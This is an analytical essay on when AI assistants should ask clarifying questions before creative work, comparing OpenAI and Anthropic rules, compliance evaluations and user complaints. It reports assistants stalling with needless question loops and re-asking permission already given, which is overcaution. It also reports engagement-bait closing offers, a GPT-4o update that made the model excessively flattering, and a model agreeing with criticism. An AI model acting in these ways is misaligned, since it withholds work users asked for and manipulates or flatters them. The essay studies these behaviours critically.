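The companies agree that the assistant should write Ruth's poem without asking her questions first. The only difference is that OpenAI's assistant may add a line about which details would help. Ruth can ignore that line, though it suggests that her poem isn't final.

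For the card, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask first so that it doesn't write a useless draft, while Anthropic wants it to write first so that the user doesn't have to answer a string of questions. A user with a favorite story about their husband will probably do better with OpenAI's approach, since the question prompts them to tell it. Anthropic's approach is better for someone standing in a shop who needs four lines to copy onto a card. The two approaches differ less if the assistant remembers the husband from earlier conversations, because by the logic of the Giants example, OpenAI's assistant could then write the card without asking.

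The logo is a harder case because it involves matters of taste and also a fact the assistant can't guess, the shop's name. Both companies want the assistant to check what it already has access to before asking the user, and Claude can search past chats if the user has turned that feature on. If the name isn't there, OpenAI's assistant would have good reason to ask for it. Claude could arguably go ahead with a picture of a wheel, because a logo doesn't need words.

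That leaves the colors and the style. Although a shop may keep its logo for twenty years, a wrong guess about these does little harm in a first draft, because the owner will see the drawing before any sign-maker does. A bad first version wastes a minute, and the decision to ask depends on that loss rather than on the importance of the final logo.

An assistant that can act on its own work has more reason to ask first. If the user wants the card written and sent, the first draft goes to the husband and nobody can take it back. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an assistant asking for confirmation before a sensitive or irreversible action should make clear what it will send and who will receive it. OpenAI's newer advice to developers is similar. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the suggested prompts for this model, released in November 2026,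 tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes a lot, it gets stuck, or the user has to make a decision.

The same guidance describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. An assistant could then write the rest of the card while it waits to hear how the couple met. OpenAI has tried something similar in ChatGPT itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, could show a plan at the start so that the user could change course partway through. Omar could read the plan for a long story and ask for changes, while Ruth could skip it if she didn't want to know the ending.

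Companies also adjust what their models say after finishing the work. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasing phrases such as "If you want…", which often introduce a closing offer. This conflicts slightly with the 2025 rule, since an assistant that tells a user what information would help is likely to begin with those words. Under a narrower limit in Anthropic's prompt, Claude shouldn't try to get another message from someone who indicates that they are ready to end the conversation. Ruth gives no such signal before she reads her poem, so the limit wouldn't prevent a first closing offer.

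### Delegated tasks and delegated taste

Neither OpenAI's 2025 rule on clarifying questions nor Anthropic's section on acting and clarifying distinguishes details the user left out from details the user wanted the AI to choose. In weighing wrong assumptions, OpenAI presupposes that some assumption would be right. Anthropic's "reasonable attempt" is closer to what Ruth wants, but it's a modest standard for someone who hoped to be surprised, since a predictable poem about twilight could meet it.

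OpenAI's system of authority lets users explicitly delegate choices to the assistant. It ranks every instruction, and its rule on clarifying questions belongs to the lowest rank, called guidelines. Users can override a guideline implicitly, through context or their past behavior. For example, OpenAI says that someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, "surprise me" lifts any expectation that the assistant will ask about the subject, and a long record of answering "you decide" might do the same. A user who says nothing depends on the assistant to infer whether they want to be asked.

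OpenAI has written much more about delegation when a model takes actions for a user. In September 2025 it added a principle that the assistant should act within an agreed scope, like a consultant whose contract specifies the permitted actions and costs. Clubic describes an example from the 2026 version in which the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking a business trip to London. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, and the model may not invent a death in the family.

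That example carries over well to creative work. A user who tells the assistant to put whatever it likes in a card for their husband has let it choose the tone, imagery and jokes, but probably hasn't given it permission to invent a holiday the couple never took. The rules about scope are meant to keep a model from doing too much with its authority, but when writing a poem, the assistant is more likely to do too little with it by choosing the first subject it comes up with.

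### Whether the models follow the rules

A written rule records what a company intends, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the spec partly describes the company's models and partly sets a target for them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the latest version.

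OpenAI has measured how well its models follow earlier versions of its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports tests of six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the spec and a note on what the conversation was meant to test. A reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

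Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for the rule about clarifying questions, and with fewer than three conversations per point on average, such a score would be unreliable anyway. They also warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by how important or common each case is. The test leaves out images, so it wouldn't cover a drawn logo.

One of the test conversations does involve a creative choice. A developer has told a bot to reply with only a single haiku. A user who wants a romantic haiku for their partner asks for three to choose from. The compliant reply is one haiku, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Someone like Jill, who needs to compare a few poems before she knows what she likes, would have to ask three times to get three. Whether an assistant asks, chooses or offers options can therefore depend on both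 the company that trained the model and the company that built the app.

*SpecEval* (2025), a test by researchers outside OpenAI, checked 16 models against more than 100 statements from companies' published rules and found differences in compliance of up to 20%. It also describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's own rules.

Even a perfect score would not answer Ruth's question. Guo and Wolfe's grader judges replies against the Model Spec, so if it were given the 2025 card example, it could mark down a model that skipped the questions and wrote a card the user loved. Compliance tests measure whether a model behaves as the company intended, and finding out whether the company intended the right thing requires asking the people who wanted the card.

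## What users complain about and ask for

People who write about AI assistants on forums, blogs and technology sites usually do so because something has annoyed them. Their complaints about how an assistant handles a request fall into four groups, and only one group, complaints about questions the assistant asks before doing any work, directly concerns unwelcome clarifying questions. The table counts the posts and articles discussed below, and a longer search would find more.

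| Complaint | Reports | What the users were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before any work is done | 4 | Writing code (3), designing web pages (1) |
| Closing offers after the work is done | 5 | Asking about heart surgery, home networking and the Turing test, among other things |
| Guesses that missed | 5 | Making pictures (2), an email, a text game and a film script |
| The burden of writing detailed prompts | 1 | Talking through ideas |

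None of the four people who objected to early questions had asked for a poem, a story or a picture, and none of the 15 reports is about a music generator. Writers and artists may well get unwelcome questions too, but these reports provide little evidence of it.

### Questions before any work

In *Endless question loop when asking for code*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes answering more than ten questions from GPT-5 without getting any code. One of its replies was "I need one more FINAL clarification before I can begin." It also kept saying that the code would come in its next message. A second user had the same problem with GPT-5.3 Instant.

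In *Total non-starter*, Dan_B complains that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI, had begun to ask questions in every new chat, including whether he wanted it to do what he had just requested. Someone who has just given an instruction has already answered that question, so asking it has almost no value. He thought Cursor should ask questions about 1% of the time, in "really indecisive situations".

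The nearest case to creative work involves Claude Design, an Anthropic tool for designing pages and interfaces. *A brief overview of Claude Design* reports mixed feelings about using it to design pages for browsing books. The results were decent, but the tool asked questions at every step, such as how many variations to make, and asked for a review of each element of the design.

*Claude Design*, a post on the blog of the software company Builder.io, also praises the tool's many opening questions, calling them "very freeing". The writer doesn't always know what they want at the start, so they are more like Jill than Omar. Jill would find an open question hard, but these questions filled the whole screen, let the writer choose several answers at once and left space to sketch, so they worked partly as samples to react to.

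### People who want to be interviewed

The strongest support for asking first comes from *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, a discussion that the user pretext started on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Discussing Anthropic's instruction to make an attempt before interviewing people, at least ten users wrote that they preferred to be asked or that Claude asked too little. One had tried similar instructions and found that "the results are never good". Another makes the model interview them before every project and saves the answers in a file that overrides the plan. A third tells Claude to ask instead of assuming when it doesn't know something, which has reduced the work they have to undo.

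Only one person clearly described wanting the opposite. This user sometimes hints at a task by asking a leading question, and wants Claude to do the task. They joked that they were "the part of the distribution that ruins things for you". The same words can come from someone who wants an answer or someone who wants action, so a single default will annoy one of them.

The kind of task probably explains much of the preference for questions. Most of the commenters who mentioned a task were talking about programming, and nobody in the exchange mentioned a poem, a story or a picture. Programmers usually have a definite goal, so *d*, the chance that they have delegated the choice, is low. A wrong guess can also damage a project or make them check a large change before they notice the mistake, so *r*, the effort of redoing the work, is high. The rule for when to ask would therefore often favor a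 question. Several commenters were also worried about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although the instruction they were discussing was for the chat apps. Even if they are right about code, Anthropic's approach could still be right for poems.

But the task alone can't explain why some users like questions and others don't, since the angriest complaints also came from people who were coding. The questions differed too. One commenter in pretext's discussion likes multiple-choice questions because they explain the possible paths, while Dan_B was being asked for permission he had already given.

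One commenter also found a way to get the benefit of questions without answering them all. Before the main AI starts a task, it must describe its plan to a second AI, which can't see the code and can only ask questions. The commenter reports that this produces better plans. A writing assistant could use the same method on Ruth's poem. The second AI could ask why the poem is about herons, and the first would have to find a reason or a better subject. Ruth would wait a few seconds longer, and the poem would still be a surprise.

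### Requests for questions in creative work

Some people outside programming also want to be asked. In *Suggestion for ChatGPT enhancement and AI enhancement responses*, a user of ChatGPT's free plan wants it to confirm complicated picture requests before it starts. The plan allows only a limited number of pictures, and a misunderstanding uses one up. The user means detailed requests, with several people, exact positions or elements that must stay the same. Open requests are almost the opposite, but the limit matters for them too, because a draft can replace a question only if the user has another picture left.

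A second user in the same discussion supports confirmation for a different reason. ChatGPT often started making pictures when the user had asked only for text, sometimes dozens of times a day. Here the assistant misjudged which service the user wanted, the kind of uncertainty that Horvitz's LookOut was designed to handle.

In *I'm tired of having to turn every message into a prompt*, the forum user mint.di.bambolina asks for "a brief clarifying question" when the intent is unclear. But the user is comparing a question with being corrected, which is much worse than a reasonable guess. In the post's example, the user wonders whether two characters have been in love all along, and ChatGPT warns against drawing that conclusion. The user would prefer a reply that takes up the idea and looks for evidence for and against it, with a question as the second choice.

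*Creative, But Not Quite Right. Can ChatGPT handle ambiguous prompts properly?* criticizes ChatGPT for writing a story from a vague prompt without first asking about format, topic or style. The tester calls the story high-quality but the test only a partial success, because they think a model should ask when a prompt is vague. That assumes the answer to the question being tested. When the tester asked ChatGPT why it hadn't asked, it replied "That's on me" and promised to do better. This reply is weak evidence of a mistake, because models often agree with criticism and the tester had already implied what the right answer was.

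Writers can also ask the AI to question them. In OpenAI's *Writing with AI*, a promotional page, the writer Stew Fortier describes prompting ChatGPT to ask him questions that draw out his ideas. He wants to do the writing himself, so his experience is weak evidence of what people want when they ask for a finished poem.

### Closing offers and the change to GPT-5.3 Instant

Complaints about offers at the end of answers are easier to find in the technology press. With GPT-5, ChatGPT often ended answers with a question that began "Want me to…?" *I fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT*, in Tom's Guide, says that the repetition interrupts work and that the writer wants to steer the conversation herself. The petition *Remove Follow-Up Questions from ChatGPT* calls the questions repetitive and manipulative.

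On March 11, 2026, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) expressed relief that the closing questions had stopped.

TechRadar's senior AI editor was less pleased, because ChatGPT was now making offers that began "If you want". In *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, he describes asking about heart valve replacement and getting a perfectly good answer. ChatGPT then offered four more topics, including famous people who had had the operation, and added that "there are quite a few". He spent half an hour reading about them. He suspected that the offers were meant to keep him in the conversation, though he also wrote that he didn't mind them too much.

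On March 16, 2026, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant meant to reduce "If you want…" and similar teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI gave no reason or figures for the change, and it described changing the wording of closing offers, not ending them.

In May, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that the new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". OpenAI didn't specify whether these questions came before or after the work, so this change isn't good evidence about clarifying questions.

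Ruth can ignore most closing offers, but a teaser could still spoil her poem a little. If the assistant ended with "If you want, I can show you the one change that would make this poem unforgettable", she might reasonably wonder why it hadn't already made the change, since she had asked it to use its judgment.

An assistant can offer suggestions outside its reply. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in its coding app, Codex, that puts a suggested next message in the box where the user types. The user can accept it with one key or type something else. If an assistant did this after writing a poem, Jill could easily ask for a lighter version, and Ruth would get a reply that ends with the poem.

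### Guesses that missed

Asking a question would have helped with only some of the bad guesses users complain about. One user in *I am getting more frustrated with chaGPT and here is why!* had told ChatGPT never to write "reaching out", but its drafts of an email to a music magazine kept using the phrase. He had already stated his preference, so the assistant had nothing to ask. Another user in the same discussion wanted to play a text game in which they and ChatGPT took turns writing the story, but ChatGPT responded with pages of Python code. Asking whether to play the game or program it might have helped at first, but the user had already asked ChatGPT repeatedly to keep things simple.

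*Feedback on GPT-5.3 Instant* comes from someone who uses the model for film writing, where people often imply what they want without stating it. They report that the model fixes on a single point and keeps challenging it instead of following their creative direction. This is closer to Omar's problem, since the assistant hasn't understood what the user wants. But this user wants the model to read context better, and a model that misreads context may also ask the wrong questions.

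Harley182838, in *Image generator completely rewriting the style lately*, reports that asking for one small fix changes the whole style of the picture. The case for drafting first depends on corrections being easy. If each correction also undoes choices the user liked, *r* is much higher than the time it takes to type the correction, and asking first becomes more attractive. Another option is to fix how the assistant edits pictures, which would help everyone who asks for changes.

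In *I'd like the image generation process to be conversational like ChatGPT 4o* (2025), a user tells Adobe that three options are no help if none is right. The user knows what they want and found that talking to ChatGPT got them there efficiently, like directing a junior designer. The complaint supports Ram and colleagues' view that designers rely too much on showing options to people who already have an answer. But the user doesn't ask for questions before the first picture, and the conversation they describe could equally be one in which they correct one draft after another.

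### The burden of explaining everything

mint.di.bambolina is also tired of planning each message to prevent misunderstandings. Before sending one, this user considers whether to explain that it is a joke, a hypothesis or just thinking out loud. That effort belongs in any comparison between asking and choosing, because an assistant that demands complete instructions at the start has only moved the work from answering questions to writing the prompt.

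Settings could reduce the burden by letting people say once whether they want questions. Users have tried this both to stop questions and to get more of them. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" didn't stop the closing offers, but a more explicit instruction never to end a response by asking a question did. That wording could also stop an assistant from asking Omar about his friend when it needed to. On Hacker News, people who wanted more questions had similar trouble, and one had to keep reminding Claude to ask. These reports are about particular models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

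### What complaints can show

Dan_B's post shows that needless questions can make a tool seem unusable to at least one person. A laboratory study that pays people to answer such questions could easily miss this. But one post can't show how many users feel the same way, and counting complaints can give a badly distorted estimate.

As a made-up example, suppose an assistant asks 1,000 people what their poem should be about, and 900 are glad and 100 are annoyed. If 5% of the annoyed people and 0.1% of the glad ones post about it, there will be five complaints and about one post of praise, even though 90% of people liked the question. Posts can also overstate how many people want more questions. A discussion of an instruction to ask less, such as the one on Hacker News, will attract people who want an assistant to ask more.

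Users can also be wrong about the cause of a problem. When another forum member, who hadn't noticed the problem, asked for details, mint.di.bambolina looked through old conversations and decided that the post had mixed up two problems from different periods. The user then asked the model to explain the change and found its explanation convincing, but a model's account of its own workings is not reliable evidence.

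### What surveys and logs leave out

Surveys and conversation logs can include people who never complain, but the studies covered so far didn't measure whether users wanted the AI to choose for them. Herlihy et al. and Kirsten et al. estimated how often chatbot requests leave something out, but neither counted how many people left a creative choice open on purpose. Most of the image-generation users Hahn et al. surveyed liked the idea of clarifying questions, but someone can like the idea and still not want to be asked in some situations.

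If an assistant rarely asks questions, its logs also contain little evidence about how people respond to them. A company could collect better evidence by having its assistant ask a random share of users about their open creative requests, then counting how many answer, how many reply "you decide" and how many leave.

It would be hard to tell why people left. One commenter in pretext's discussion sometimes abandons a session after a good question, because it reveals that the whole plan was wrong. The commenter suspects that the company's statistics count this as a failure, even though the question saved a lot of work. Someone who closes the window when asked what their poem should be about may have had a similar realization, or may have just given up on getting a poem. The company would have to ask some of these people why they left, and those who left because they dislike questions are unlikely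 to answer.
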